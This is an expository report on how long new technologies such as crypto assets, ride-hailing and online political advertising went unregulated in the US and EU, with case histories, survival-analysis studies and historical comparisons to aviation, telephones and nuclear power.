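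On 18 August 2026 the SEC proposed Regulation Crypto Assets. According to *SEC Proposes Regulation Crypto Assets*, a summary by the law firm Paul Hastings, two exemptions would let start-ups raise up to $5 million over four years and larger projects up to $75 million in each 12-month period. The proposal would also define when a token stops being subject to securities law, and override state registration requirements. *SEC Proposes New “Regulation Crypto Assets”* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the SEC's first offering regime designed for crypto, after nearly a decade of informal guidance and enforcement.

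Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Van Hollen asked the SEC in late November to withdraw two crypto measures, warning of loopholes and weaker investor protection (Ishtiaque, 2026, *US Senators Warn SEC's Crypto Proposal Could Weaken Securities Laws and Oversight*). If the SEC adopts the proposal, its response will mostly loosen small issuers' obligations.

### New crypto statutes in Washington and Brussels

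Congress has passed one major crypto statute, the GENIUS Act of July 2025. It regulates *stablecoins*, tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers will need approval and must hold safe reserves against every token. The Act came about 11 years after the 2014 launch of Tether, which became the largest stablecoin. The Act's main duties take effect up to 18 months after passage, on 18 January 2027 or 120 days after the main federal regulators issue final rules, whichever is earlier. A proposed rule on stablecoins appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on 2 March, and Paul Hastings noted that in August the Treasury and the federal bank regulator were still working on the details.

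The wider bill, the CLARITY Act, would divide supervision of crypto markets between the SEC and the CFTC. The House passed it by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025, and the Senate Banking Committee approved a version by 15 to 9 in May 2026. On 15 September 2026 it failed a procedural vote in the full Senate. The vote was 49 to 50, short of the 60 needed, with all the Democrats and four Republicans opposed, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). John Thune, the majority leader, had called the bill the "next logical step" after the stablecoin law.

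NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) described the bill as an attempt to set the sector's first rules of the road. It would have been the first comprehensive framework written for crypto, but FinCEN had already been applying its older rules to exchanges for 13 years. The day after the vote, banks and exchanges were already looking to the SEC and CFTC for the answers Congress had not given, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto’s DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC* (2026).

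In mid-November Senator Cynthia Lummis argued that the CLARITY Act did close a token loophole that Democrats had objected to. *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (Daodu, 2026) treated its passage before January as an open question. A bill that has not passed when a Congress ends has to start again in the next one. As of early December 2026, 215 months after Bitcoin's launch, the lag has not ended, so this case is right-censored.

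The European Union wrote a dedicated crypto code, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which became law in 2023. The European Central Bank had published a study of virtual currency schemes in October 2012, shortly before FinCEN's guidance. MiCA's stablecoin rules applied from 30 June 2024 and its rules for exchanges and other service providers from 30 December 2024, more than 12 years after the study. Firms already operating under national law could continue without a MiCA licence for up to 18 months, until 1 July 2026, but each country could shorten the period. The Netherlands allowed six months and France the full 18, so a firm in France could operate without a licence for a year longer than an identical firm in the Netherlands.

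Europe was slower than the United States to regulate bitcoin exchanges against money laundering. European law did not require these rules to cover exchanges until January 2020, almost seven years after FinCEN applied the US rules. Europe was first to finish rules on licensing and market conduct, and the United States still has no equivalent federal statute.

### Ride-hailing

Ride-hailing had a shorter recognition lag, probably because cars picking up passengers are hard to hide from a transport regulator. Uber started in San Francisco in 2010 with licensed limousine drivers. Two other start-ups there, Sidecar and Lyft, took the bigger legal step in summer 2012 by letting people without commercial licences carry passengers in their own cars. Passengers paid a suggested "donation", which let the companies argue that nobody was selling a ride.

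The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses limousine services, sent cease-and-desist letters in August 2012, about two months after the ride-hailing launches. In November it cited Lyft, Sidecar and Uber for $20,000 each. In December it opened a formal rulemaking, and in January 2013 it let Lyft and Uber operate under interim safety agreements while it worked out the rules.

The commission adopted those rules on 19 September 2013, in Decision 13-09-045. They created a new kind of business, the *transportation network company*, which had to get a permit, check drivers' criminal records, train drivers, inspect their cars and carry $1 million of insurance for each incident. The first citations came 10 months before these rules, the first written for the business, so the enforcement lag was negative. The citations did not end the companies' opportunity to benefit from the lag.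 The rules ended the companies' legal uncertainty by permitting most of what they were already doing, while excluding drivers with disqualifying records and cars that failed inspection.

Uber had been slower than its rivals to use unlicensed drivers. In April 2013 its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, published a policy paper explaining when it would follow them. If a competitor had operated in a city for 30 days without direct enforcement, Uber would treat that as tacit approval. Two months is a fast response compared with those in the crypto record, but if a regulator took that long to consider its position, Uber would assume it had approved before it reached a decision.

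The new rules left a gap in insurance between rides. On New Year's Eve 2013, an Uber driver in San Francisco struck and killed a six-year-old girl, Sofia Liu, and Uber said its insurance did not apply because the driver was between rides. In September 2014 California passed a law requiring coverage for that period, and the law took effect in July 2015. The commission had issued its decision 15 months after the first launches, but the response to this risk took about three years.

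Colorado passed the first state ride-hailing statute in June 2014, two years after the San Francisco launches. But Lyft had reached Denver only in the second half of 2013, so the local lag was under a year. Places that ride-hailing reaches later can copy earlier rules and anticipate its arrival. Measuring every state's lag from the 2012 launches in San Francisco would hide both advantages.

Some binding rules never took effect. In March 2014 Seattle's council voted to limit each ride-hailing company to 150 drivers on the road at one time. A coalition funded by the companies collected enough signatures to force a referendum, which suspended the ordinance, and in July the council replaced it with one that had no cap. A data set that recorded the March vote as Seattle's first binding rule would date the end of the window by a cap that never applied.

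State legislatures could also overturn city rules. Austin required fingerprint checks for drivers, and Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a ballot measure to replace the requirement. They lost on 7 May 2016 and left the city two days later. In May 2017, Texas passed a law that put ride-hailing under state control and overrode local rules, and the companies returned after a year away. Many other states passed laws that limited their cities in the same way.

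### Greyball and UberPop

The New York Times revealed in March 2017 that Uber had used a tool called Greyball to avoid inspectors. To find officials among the app's users, Uber employees drew a digital boundary around government offices and watched who opened and closed the app there. They also checked whether an account's credit card came from a police credit union, and looked up the cheap phones on sale in local shops, because inspectors bought such phones to set up extra accounts. Uber then tagged the suspected officials, who saw imaginary cars or none at all when they opened the app. If a real driver accepted a tagged person's request, Uber could tell the driver to cancel.

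Portland, Oregon, was the best-documented case. Uber started there without permission in December 2014. The city's later investigation found that the company had tagged 17 accounts in about two weeks and refused 29 ride requests from them. Uber defended the tool as protection against people who broke its terms of service, including competitors and people who might attack drivers. After the tool became public, Uber said it would stop using it against regulators.

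Uber's Greyball tool affects the timelines because an enforcement date depends on a successful inspection. An inspector who cannot get a ride cannot record a violation, so the city's files look much the same as they would if Uber had obeyed the law. Any count of fines from cities where Uber used the tool is therefore a minimum, and correcting it would require knowing how many inspectors failed to get a car. The public learned of the Portland episode 27 months after it happened.

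These methods did not save UberPop, Uber's European service with unlicensed drivers. It started in Paris in February 2014 and reached Amsterdam at the end of July. On 8 December 2014 the Dutch appeals tribunal for trade and industry ruled that it broke the Passenger Transport Act, because the drivers took payment without a taxi licence. Uber kept running the service while it contested the ruling and pressed for a change in the law. Inspectors continued to fine drivers, investigators searched the Amsterdam office in September 2015, and Uber closed UberPop in the Netherlands that November. It later paid more than €2 million to settle the criminal case.

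The tribunal took less than five months to issue its first ruling, and the Dutch service lasted 16 months. Uber continued to operate in the Netherlands with licensed drivers, so it failed only in its attempt to change who could drive.

The California commission that issued the citations could also create a new legal category, and it did so within about a year. In the Netherlands, a national statute required the licence. Inspectors and judges could only apply the statute, and parliament did not change it. Uber could not get a friendlier state government to override the rule, as it had in Texas. This fits Kang's argument that the strategy works on elected officials and fails with judges, except that California's commissioners gave way even though they are appointed. Whether officials can amend the rule may explain more than whether they are elected. Two places are too few to settle this, and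 they also differed in the strength of their taxi trades and the quality of existing service.

### Online political advertising in the United States

American campaign law requires many political advertisements to carry a *disclaimer*, a statement of who paid for the advertisement and whether a candidate authorised it. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) decides which communications need one. It has six members, no more than three from one party, and most decisions need four votes.

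The FEC's *Internet Communication Disclaimers and Definition of "Public Communication"* (2022) traces the history from 1994, when the commission proposed new disclaimer rules that did not mention the internet. While the FEC was considering them, the committee NewtWatch asked it about a website with information on public officials. The FEC concluded that the site was a form of general political advertising and needed a disclaimer, and it wrote that view into its final rule in October 1995, a quick response for a new medium.

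In 2002 Congress passed a campaign-finance law whose definition of "public communication" listed broadcasting, newspapers and other media but not the internet. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) copied the definition and explicitly excluded the internet, so the only online material that still needed disclaimers was political committees' own websites and mass emails. In 2004 a federal court ruled against the exclusion in *Shays v. FEC*, finding that at least some internet communications clearly counted as general political advertising. In response, the commission extended the definition in April 2006 to messages placed for a fee on someone else's website, but left unpaid messages exempt. A blogger could therefore campaign for a candidate without a disclaimer, but a committee that bought a banner on the blog had to include one.

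The 2006 explanation mentioned video, pop-ups and "directed search results", so the rule plainly covered paid search advertising. Google had opened its self-service search advertising to small buyers in October 2000. The recognition lag is thus about 66 months, and the response lag is zero. These figures don't show what an advertiser with space for only two lines of text had to do.

The disclaimer rule for political advertisements had two old exceptions, which covered items such as bumper stickers, pens and skywriting, where a full disclaimer would not fit. In 2010 Google asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) about text advertisements of up to 95 characters that linked to a page with the disclaimer. The FEC decided that the plan broke no rule but did not say whether either exception applied. Facebook asked in 2011 about advertisements of up to 160 characters with a small picture, and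 Revolution Messaging asked in 2013 about banners on phones. Neither got an answer, because no position won the four votes needed. In 2017 the FEC told one group that its image and video advertisements on Facebook needed the full disclaimer, but the members split between two rationales, neither of which had four votes.

The FEC had opened a rulemaking on the subject in October 2011 and received eight comments. It asked again in 2016 and got six. When it asked a third time, in October 2017, 149,772 people responded or signed on, and 147,320 of them wanted stronger rules or other government action. A month earlier, Facebook had disclosed that accounts linked to a Russian organisation had bought political advertisements on its site. The commission published a formal proposal in March 2018, held a hearing and released two competing drafts in 2019. For most of the period from September 2019 to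 December 2020, it had too few members to make decisions. It approved a rule on 1 December 2022, which took effect on 1 March 2023.

Six federal general elections took place between the opening of the rulemaking and its result. The surge of public comment did not bring a quick decision, as the vote came 62 months after the request that drew the comments. The FEC dates the hearing to May 2018, but FEC's *Commission adopts final rule on internet communications disclaimers* (2022) gives 27 and 28 June. A month's error makes no difference here, but it could in a faster case.

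The rule covers advertisements placed for a fee on another person's website, device, application or advertising platform. Viewers must be able to see a written disclaimer without clicking, and a disclaimer inside a video must stay up for at least four seconds. If the full text will not fit or would take up more than 25% of the advertisement, the buyer can name the payer briefly and put the rest one click away, much as Google had proposed 12 years earlier. A small group that had run short advertisements with a link to its own page could therefore comply with only modest changes.

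Senators Amy Klobuchar, Mark Warner and John McCain introduced the Honest Ads Act in October 2017. The bill would have extended more of the disclosure rules for broadcasting to the internet and required large platforms to keep a public file of political advertisements from anyone who spent more than $500 in a year. Versions of it passed the House within larger election bills in 2019 and 2021 but stalled in the Senate.

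The platforms acted while the FEC and Congress were still arguing. From May 2018, 58 months before the federal rule, Facebook made American buyers of political advertisements prove their identity and location, labelled the advertisements with the payer's name and put them in a public archive. But in October 2018 journalists at Vice News applied to run advertisements labelled as paid for by each of the 100 US senators, and Facebook approved all of them. The test showed that buyers could still give a false payer's name, which a record of company policies would not reveal.

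### The European regulation

In April 2018 the European Commission called for more transparency in online political advertising as part of its policy on disinformation. It proposed a regulation in November 2021. The EU adopted Regulation 2024/900 in March 2024, and most of it applied from 10 October 2025, 90 months after the first call.

The regulation requires a label showing who paid for the advertisement, how much they paid, which election or law it concerns and whether it was aimed at particular people. Advertisers can use personal data to target people only if those people provided the data themselves and explicitly agreed to that use. They cannot profile people by religion, ethnicity or political opinion. Sponsors from outside the EU cannot buy political advertisements about a vote in the three months before it. Fines can reach 6% of a company's annual worldwide turnover.

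Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU before the rules applied, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced the same in July 2025. Both complained that the definition of political advertising was too broad and the duties unworkable. By early October 2025 the two largest sellers of online advertising had left this market. The window, in the sense used for the ticket firm, closed on or slightly before the day the regulation applied, without any fines.

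This outcome was quite different from the one the regulation describes, in which people still see political advertisements, but with labels. New parties with a few hundred euros, anonymous buyers and established parties all lost the easiest way to buy attention on these platforms, though established parties often have large followings they can reach with unpaid posts. The legal text does not show which of these groups lost most, and the dates do not show where the money and effort went next, for instance to smaller sites or to people who post without disclosing that they were paid.

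### Winners, conduct and the resulting lags

Legal victories do not reliably show who gained from the lag. Sidecar received a cease-and-desist letter alongside Lyft in 2012 and later the same kind of permit, so it looks like a winner in the Californian record. It stopped operating at the end of 2015 after losing to better-funded rivals. Regulators' files also contain nothing about any exchange that made its money in 2012 and closed before FinCEN issued its guidance, because nobody had a reason to open a file on it. Finding out what such groups kept requires their accounts, or at least market data.

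It is also hard to tell from a rule's date whether the rule changed conduct. The link is fairly clear for Munchee, which stopped when the SEC called, and for Lyft and Uber, which left Austin because of a rule they had campaigned against. In most other cases, the files show that a duty existed and that some people broke it. If violations fall after a rule takes effect, people may be complying, inspectors may have stopped looking, or a company may be hiding its cars from inspectors. Telling these explanations apart would require observing conduct before and after the rule, and preferably also in a place without one.

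The table gives dates based on the most defensible reading of each case, with the number of months since the previous event in brackets. The response lag is zero where older law already applied. "Effect" includes fines, lawsuits and company withdrawals.

| Capability and place | Launch | First official notice | First binding rule | First enforcement or effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin exchanges, US money-laundering law | January 2009 | March 2013 (50) | Existing rule (0) | First FinCEN civil action, May 2015 (26) |
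| Token sales, US securities law | July 2013 | July 2017 (48) | Existing statute (0) | First fraud case, September 2017 (2) |
| Crypto markets, comprehensive US statute | January 2009 | March 2013 (50) | None by December 2026 (165 and running) | None |
| Crypto services, EU under MiCA | January 2009 | October 2012 (45) | December 2024 (146) | Last transition period ends, July 2026 (18) |
| Rides with unlicensed drivers, California | June 2012 | August 2012 (2) | September 2013 (13) | First citations, November 2012 (−10) |
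| UberPop, Netherlands | July 2014 | Tribunal ruling, December 2014 (at most 5) | Existing statute (0) | Service ends, November 2015 (11) |
| Political search advertising, US disclaimers | October 2000 | April 2006 (66) | April 2006 (0); clear rule for short formats, March 2023 (203) | Not established |
| Targeted political advertising, EU | November 2007, Facebook's self-service system | April 2018 (125) | October 2025 (90) | Google and Meta withdraw by October 2025 (0) |

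## Statistical studies of how long technologies go unregulated

A single city or agency can't show whether a lag of 13 months is typical. Ride-hailing provides many lags to compare, because fifty American state legislatures had to decide about the same service within a few years of one another. Rosebrook (2019), in *Uber Politics*, dated every state policy on ride-hailing and short-term home rentals from 2009 to 2018. Over half the states had a ride-hailing law within 18 months of the first one, and after 36 months only eight had none. By the end of 2018, only Oregon had none. States were much slower to regulate home rentals. The first state rules came in 2011, but only 22 states had any by the end of 2018.

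### How survival analysis works

Statisticians study such data with *survival analysis*, a set of methods from medical trials that can use unfinished cases, such as states that have not yet passed a law. It estimates the *hazard*, which is the chance that a law passes in a given period if none has passed before. The estimate is the number of states that legislate during the period divided by the number that had no law when it began. If "over half" means 26 states and the clock starts with Colorado's law of June 2014, Rosebrook's figures for ride-hailing give the following hazards.

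| Months since the first state law | States without a law at the start | States that legislate | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 18 | 50 | 26 | 52% |
| 18 to 36 | 24 | 16 | 67% |
| 36 to 54 (end of 2018) | 8 | 7 | 88% |

The chance that a state goes through all three periods without passing a law is 48% × 33% × 12.5%, or about 2%, which corresponds to Oregon, the one state in fifty that did so. The hazard seems to rise over time, so a state that still had no law after three years was more likely to pass one in the next 18 months than a state at the start. Part of this rise is uncertain, because the first two hazards would both be 60% if 30 states had acted by month 18, and the last is based on only eight states.

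Oregon is easy to count by hand, but the method is useful when cases start at different times. If ride-hailing reached a town only a year before a study ended, the town counts among the cases at risk for that first year and then drops out of the calculation. This works as long as the cases that drop out resemble those that stay. The method can also give a median before every case has finished. For ride-hailing, the median state legislated less than 18 months after the first state did, or less than 42 months after the San Francisco launches of 2012. Rosebrook's data don't yet give a median for home rentals, because more than half the states were still unfinished cases when the data ended.

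Some cities lost the power to regulate before they acted, and the simple calculation handles these cases badly. When Uber arrived in Atlanta in mid-2012, the city was already a year into a review of its taxi rules. The consultant's report came in 2013, and ride-hailing had played no part in the discussion. Atlanta had adopted neither new taxi rules nor ride-hailing rules by 2015, when a Georgia law removed its power to regulate either. Treating Atlanta as an ordinary unfinished case would wrongly imply that it could still have acted later. Statisticians call an event like the Georgia law, which rules out the outcome being studied, a *competing risk*. Such events must have been common for cities, since OnLabor's *State TNC and MC legislation preemption and employment status of drivers*, a survey on a labour-law blog, lists 42 states whose ride-hailing laws override local ones.

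The totals also depend on what counts as a law. Rosebrook's 49 states include some that regulated very little. According to Mobility Lab, a transport research group, every state but Oregon required ridesharing companies or their drivers to buy particular insurance, but in several states that was the only statewide rule. OnLabor found 45 states with laws that went beyond insurance. *Testimony on Ridesharing in Louisiana* (Hyden, 2019) gives the same number for states with a full framework in May 2019, and Louisiana was not among them. The number of states without a qualifying law therefore rises from one to five under the stricter definition. The difference mattered to drivers in Louisiana because an insurance law does not settle whether a city may ban the service.

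### Which states legalised ride-hailing sooner

In *Entrepreneurship and Regulatory Voids*, Deerfield and Elert (2023) measured how long each state took to legalise ride-hailing after companies first launched the service there, often illegally. Measuring from the launch avoids counting a state as late before the service has arrived. They found that states with greater regulatory freedom, meaning lighter existing regulation of business, legalised sooner.

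The two economists had expected this from *public choice theory*, which assumes that politicians and interest groups pursue their own advantage. On that view, a state with many protective rules also has many firms that would lose if the rules were relaxed, and those firms lobby to keep them. An earlier conference paper by Deerfield found the same pattern, with less economically free states taking longer. Bruckler (2018) notes in a university news item, *Faculty Research Connects Entrepreneurship and Deregulation*, that a Charles Koch Foundation grant supported that work. Because the foundation favours deregulation, a replication would be useful, though the funding is not evidence of a mistake.

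The finding is an association across states that differ in many other ways. Lightly regulated states tend to have Republican legislatures, and the Republican Party was campaigning for Uber in 2014. The fifty states are also not independent tests. Rosebrook found that they passed nearly identical laws, with help from a model bill by the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts legislation for conservative state lawmakers. If thirty legislatures copy one bill in the same two years, their timing is weaker evidence about each state's institutions than thirty independent decisions would be. Using statistical models, Rosebrook found no strong evidence that state politics or institutions explained which states acted when.

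Rosebrook has a more mundane explanation for the difference between the two services, which is that states normally regulate insurance and cities normally regulate land use. Once the companies and their allies had presented ride-hailing as an insurance problem, it belonged with the state legislatures. Home rentals looked like a zoning matter, so the states mostly made sure of their tax revenue and left the rest to the cities. A lag might therefore be easier to predict from which office already handles something similar than from how advanced the technology is.

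A short time to legalisation also means something different from a short time to a ban, because the companies wanted these laws. In a state that legalised within a year, Uber faced legal risk only briefly and then carried on its business without it. Deerfield and Elert's result is therefore about how soon a state accommodates an entrant, and does not show that lightly regulated states are quicker to restrain anyone.

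### Bans, lobbyists and petitions

Most of the restraint came from cities. Wen, Walker and Yue (2025), in *By the People and for the People*, counted 130 local bans in 64 cities between 2009 and 2019. The count includes penalties on companies that ignored a ban and company departures after a new local rule, so one long dispute may account for several of the 130. The companies responded by lobbying state governments to overrule the cities. In 2016 Uber had 370 active lobbyists in 44 states, and Uber and Lyft together had more lobbyists than Amazon, Microsoft and Walmart combined.

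Wen and colleagues studied whether calling on users, the tactic that Barry and Pollman describe, works. For each of the fifty states and each year from 2012 to 2019, they recorded whether Uber or Lyft had asked users to sign a petition to the state government. The companies had done so in about 40 of the 400 state-years. The study measured two outcomes. The first was the state's first law permitting ride-hailing. The second was how many of four strict safety rules, which the taxi trade wanted and the companies opposed, the state had adopted. These rules required insurance above the level the companies had agreed with insurers in March 2015, fingerprint checks, an extra commercial licence, and a yearly vehicle inspection by a third party.

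For the first outcome they used the *Cox proportional hazards model*, the usual tool for this kind of question. In it, a state's hazard at any time is a baseline hazard that all states share, multiplied by a fixed factor for each of the state's characteristics:

hazard for state *i* at time *t* = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …)

The researcher does not have to assume how the baseline *h*₀ changes over time. Each *x* is a characteristic, such as whether there was a petition, and exp(*β*) is the *hazard ratio*, the number by which that characteristic multiplies the hazard. For petitions *β* was 1.555, which gives a ratio of about 4.7. This would raise a state's chance of legalising during the year from 10% to about 39%, but it does not mean that the law arrives 4.7 times sooner.

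A simple comparison of this kind would be misleading because Uber chose where to petition. A company asks its users for help when a bill is already pending, and a pending bill makes a law more likely that year with or without a petition. Wen and colleagues therefore used protests by Airbnb hosts, collected from the company's policy account on Twitter, as an *instrumental variable*, something that changes the chance of a petition but has no other connection with ride-hailing law. Airbnb grew in the same big cities at about the same time and also asked its users to protest, but it wanted different bills and dealt with different legislative committees.

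The researchers first predicted Uber's petitions from the Airbnb protests and the state's other characteristics. The part of Uber's behaviour that this prediction missed should include its private reasons for petitioning, such as a tip that a bill was about to advance. The researchers then added that part to the model of legalisation to control for those reasons and get a less biased estimate of the petition's effect.

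The weak point is the assumption that the Airbnb protests had no other connection with ride-hailing law. A legislature inclined to confront technology companies might provoke protests by Airbnb hosts and take up a ride-hailing bill in the same session. Wen and colleagues concede that the two industries' legislative outcomes could be correlated, so they make no causal claims.

More surprisingly, states where the companies had mobilised users ended up with safety rules about 75% stricter than those in similar states. The absolute difference is modest. By 2019, among the 49 states that had legalised, Wen and colleagues counted ten with the higher insurance, five with fingerprinting, ten with the extra licence and fourteen with the inspection. That is an average of 0.8 rules per state out of a possible four, so 75% more is roughly half a rule. Still, the petition helped bring about a law while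 apparently making it stricter for the companies. Ordinary lobbying was associated with both a better chance of legalisation and looser rules. When ride-hailing companies' share of a state's lobbyists rose by one standard deviation (about three-quarters of a percentage point), the hazard of legalisation rose by almost 50% and strictness fell by 20%.

Wen and colleagues tested several explanations for the stricter rules. The pattern also held for rules that states passed after legalising, when the companies had nothing left to bargain for, so it probably did not arise because the companies accepted stricter rules in exchange for a law. The effect was larger where the parties were close in the legislature and where the press had reported more on assaults and crashes, as one would expect if petitions made politicians pay attention to voters. It also appeared only where users could edit the message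 before sending it, which they could in 54% of the campaigns. Some users may have asked for safer rides as well as legal ones. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has seen the messages.

The number of signatures made no measurable difference, but the counts came from archived web pages and vague newspaper reports and were probably too poor to show one. Uber's petitions peaked in 2015 and then fell sharply, while its lobbying kept growing. Wen and colleagues suggest that Uber might have learned about the drawback. A simpler explanation is that most states had legalised its service by then, so it had less to petition for.

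### Where the clock starts in each country

The interval between launch and response also depends on when a service arrives. Kim and Suh (2021), in *Spreading the sharing economy*, studied when Uber first opened in each country between 2010 and 2017. Their simplest model covers 142 countries, of which Uber had entered 77 and not yet entered 65. The event in the model is Uber's decision to enter, so a high hazard means an early start and does not measure how soon the authorities responded.

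Kim and Suh found that Uber tended to enter countries with a stronger rule of law sooner, even though it often launched first and asked for permission later. They used the World Bank's governance scores, which run from −2.5 to 2.5. Each additional point for the rule of law roughly doubled the hazard of entry (a ratio of 1.96 in the simplest model and 1.86 in the fullest). Each additional point for regulatory quality, meaning clear and predictable rules that favour private business, multiplied it by 2.7 to 3.5. They argue that a company already running a legal risk looks for countries where courts and regulators are at least predictable. The exceptions include India and the Philippines, which Uber entered early (in August 2013 and February 2014) despite their low scores.

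The explanation is plausible, but the data cannot separate it well from the effect of wealth. The models include the total size of each economy and its population, but not income per person, and rich countries usually score highly on both measures of governance. The two scores are also so closely correlated (0.93) that Kim and Suh had to test them in separate models, so the results don't show which one matters. Adding political controls reduced the sample from 142 countries to 129, and adding trade, tourism and employment reduced it to 88.

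The study covers only one part of the usable-window formula, *D*, the time until people have access, and only as chosen by one company. If well-governed countries get access earlier but also respond earlier, their window may be no longer than elsewhere. Counting every lag from Uber's start in San Francisco, which already distorted the figure for Denver, distorts comparisons between countries much more. Ecuador got Uber in July 2017, so a rule passed there that December would have a lag of 89 months counted from San Francisco's start, but five months counted from Ecuador's.

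### How many states before a national law

Studies of one industry don't show whether the same factors matter for other laws. Connor and Clauset (2018), in *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law*, collected 170 policies that began in the states, from health rules to criminal sentencing. Of these, 81 later became national through Congress, a court or a presidential order. Connor and Clauset tried to predict which ones, using 40 facts about each policy and the states that adopted it first, such as whether those states were rich, urban or liberal. Their best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for guessing that no policy would become national.

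On average, 24.8 states had adopted a policy before it became national. The average is a poor guide because the numbers were spread almost evenly from one state to 49, and policies with fewer than 13 or more than 37 states were nearly as common as those in between. The number of states also doesn't show how much time had passed. Ride-hailing laws reached 25 states in under 18 months and went on to reach 49 as state law, while rules for home rentals had not reached 25 after about eight years.

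### Aviation, telephones and nuclear power

Writers on AI governance sometimes use older technologies as a baseline. They cite 23 years from the first flight to federal regulation of aviation, 58 years from the first telephone patent to the Federal Communications Commission, and 4 years for nuclear power. These figures are roughly right but not comparable, because the aviation period ends with a statute and the telephone period ends with a dedicated agency. The table measures all three technologies the same way, with completed years in brackets.

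| Technology and start | Early state law | First federal statute | Dedicated federal regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, first powered flight, December 1903 | Connecticut, 1911 (7) | Air Commerce Act, May 1926 (22) | Civil Aeronautics Authority, 1938 (34); Federal Aviation Agency, 1958 (54) |
| Telephone, Bell's patent, March 1876 | Indiana, 1885 (9) | Mann-Elkins Act, June 1910 (34) | Federal Communications Commission, June 1934 (58) |
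| Nuclear power, first reactor, December 1942 | None before the federal statute | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 (3) | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, January 1975 (32) |

The familiar figure of 23 years for aviation comes from subtracting 1903 from 1926; the exact interval is 22 years and 5 months. The choice of endpoint has a larger effect. In the usual comparison, telephones went unregulated for 35 years longer than aeroplanes, but the difference is 12 years if both intervals end at the first federal statute. The telephone statute put interstate companies under the railway regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, so they were regulated but had no agency of their own. Indiana had capped telephone charges 25 years earlier. Nuclear power was regulated fastest of the three by one endpoint but took 32 years by another, because until 1975 the same commission both promoted reactors and regulated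 their safety.

The starting points are worse. In 1903 only the Wright brothers could fly an aeroplane under control for any distance, so other small groups could not yet use the technology. Many small operators entered the business only after the First World War, when the American government sold surplus training planes for a few hundred dollars each and pilots toured the country selling rides. Counting from 1919, the federal statute took about seven years. Bell's main telephone patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and independent companies could then compete legally for about 16 years before the act of 1910.

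Nuclear power had no unregulated window. The first reactor was a secret government project during the war, and the 1946 statute kept reactors and their fuel under government ownership. Private companies could not own a reactor until Congress changed the law in 1954. The four-year figure therefore measures how quickly a government wrote rules for its own programme, which is no precedent for a technology that private firms release to the public.

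The intervals to a federal statute are about 7, 16 and 0 years when measured from the time small groups could use the technologies, rather than 23, 58 and 4. Three cases are far too few to show a trend towards faster or slower responses over the century on either measure.

### The cases that nobody remembers

Selection bias also affects all these studies. Researchers wrote about ride-hailing because it had become enormous, which it could do partly because no law stopped it early. Technologies often become famous because the law was late, so the average lag in famous cases is longer than the average for all technologies.

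Studying mainly the technologies that became important can greatly overstate the average lag. If 80 of 100 new services meet an effective response after 12 months and the other 20 after 60 months, the true average is 21.6 months. If historians then write up half of the slow cases, because those grew into big companies, but only one in twenty of the fast ones, their books will contain ten slow cases and four fast ones. The average in those books will be 46 months, more than double the true figure. A survival analysis that follows all fifty states removes this bias within ride-hailing, because the data include both slow and quick states, but it does not correct for the choice to study ride-hailing. Correcting for that would require listing new capabilities when they appear, before anyone knows which will matter, and following every one.

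A list of statutes can also understate the lag, because it omits technologies that never got one. Nobody knows whether this error is larger than the opposite one, and the answer probably differs between a list of laws and a list of famous companies.

Some services that were shut down quickly did become famous, and they show what the missing cases might look like. Shawn Fanning, an 18-year-old student, released Napster in June 1999. The program let people copy music from one another's computers, and Napster's own servers kept the index of who had which song. The record companies sued six months later. They didn't need a new statute, because copyright law already made a business liable for knowingly helping others to infringe, or for profiting from infringement it could have stopped. A federal judge ordered Napster to stop the copying in July 2000, but an appeals court suspended the order two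 days later. In February 2001 the appeals court upheld most of the judge's reasoning, and a revised order followed in March. Napster had more than 20 million users at its height, but it went offline in July 2001, 25 months after launch.

The window had closed for Napster, but people went on copying music. Kazaa and Grokster, which both appeared in 2001, worked without a central index, so there was no single server for a judge to shut down. The Supreme Court did not rule against Grokster until June 2005. The window for file-sharing companies was therefore 25 months if it ended with Napster's closure, or 72 months if it ended with the Grokster ruling.

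Facebook's currency, Libra, never launched. Facebook announced it on 18 June 2019 with 27 partners, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal. That day Maxine Waters, chair of the House Financial Services Committee, called for a halt, and both houses of Congress held hearings in July. In September the French finance minister said France could not authorise Libra on European soil. On 8 October two senators wrote to Visa, Mastercard and Stripe, warning that taking part could bring closer scrutiny of all their payment business. PayPal had already left, and those three companies left on 11 October, less than four months after the announcement.

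Again no new law was necessary, because the partners depended on regulators' goodwill for their existing business. Facebook's association scaled the plan down in 2020, renamed it Diem, and sold its technology to a bank in January 2022 without having issued any coins to the public.

Both cases were included because they ended quickly, so they cannot show how common quick endings are. But Libra can be compared with Tether, whose dollar token had been on sale since 2014 and faced no American stablecoin statute until 2025. Facebook had more than two billion users and famous partners, and politicians objected within hours of the Libra plan's publication. Tether began as a small company that few people in Washington had heard of, and it had years to grow.

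## Market records of what early entrants gained and kept

Records of token sales come closest to showing how much money people made in a legal gap, because buyers mostly paid over public blockchains and several websites listed the sales as they happened. These sales became known as *initial coin offerings*, or ICOs, after the initial public offering in which a company first sells shares to the public. Most ICO buyers got tokens rather than a share of the company. The tokens would one day pay for the company's product, which usually did not exist yet, and buyers could resell them in the meantime.

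### What token sellers raised

Initial coin offerings (ICOs) raised less than $100 million in 2016, $4 billion in 2017 and $26 billion in 2018, according to *Anatomy of ICOs* (Lyandres, Palazzo and Rabetti, 2019). *What determines success in initial coin offerings?* (Roosenboom, van der Kolk and de Jong, 2020) gives a higher total for 2017, $5.4 billion. *Initial Coin Offerings* (Momtaz, 2020) gives $27 billion for all sales up to the end of 2019, which is less than the $30 billion that *Anatomy of ICOs* gives for 2017 and 2018 alone.

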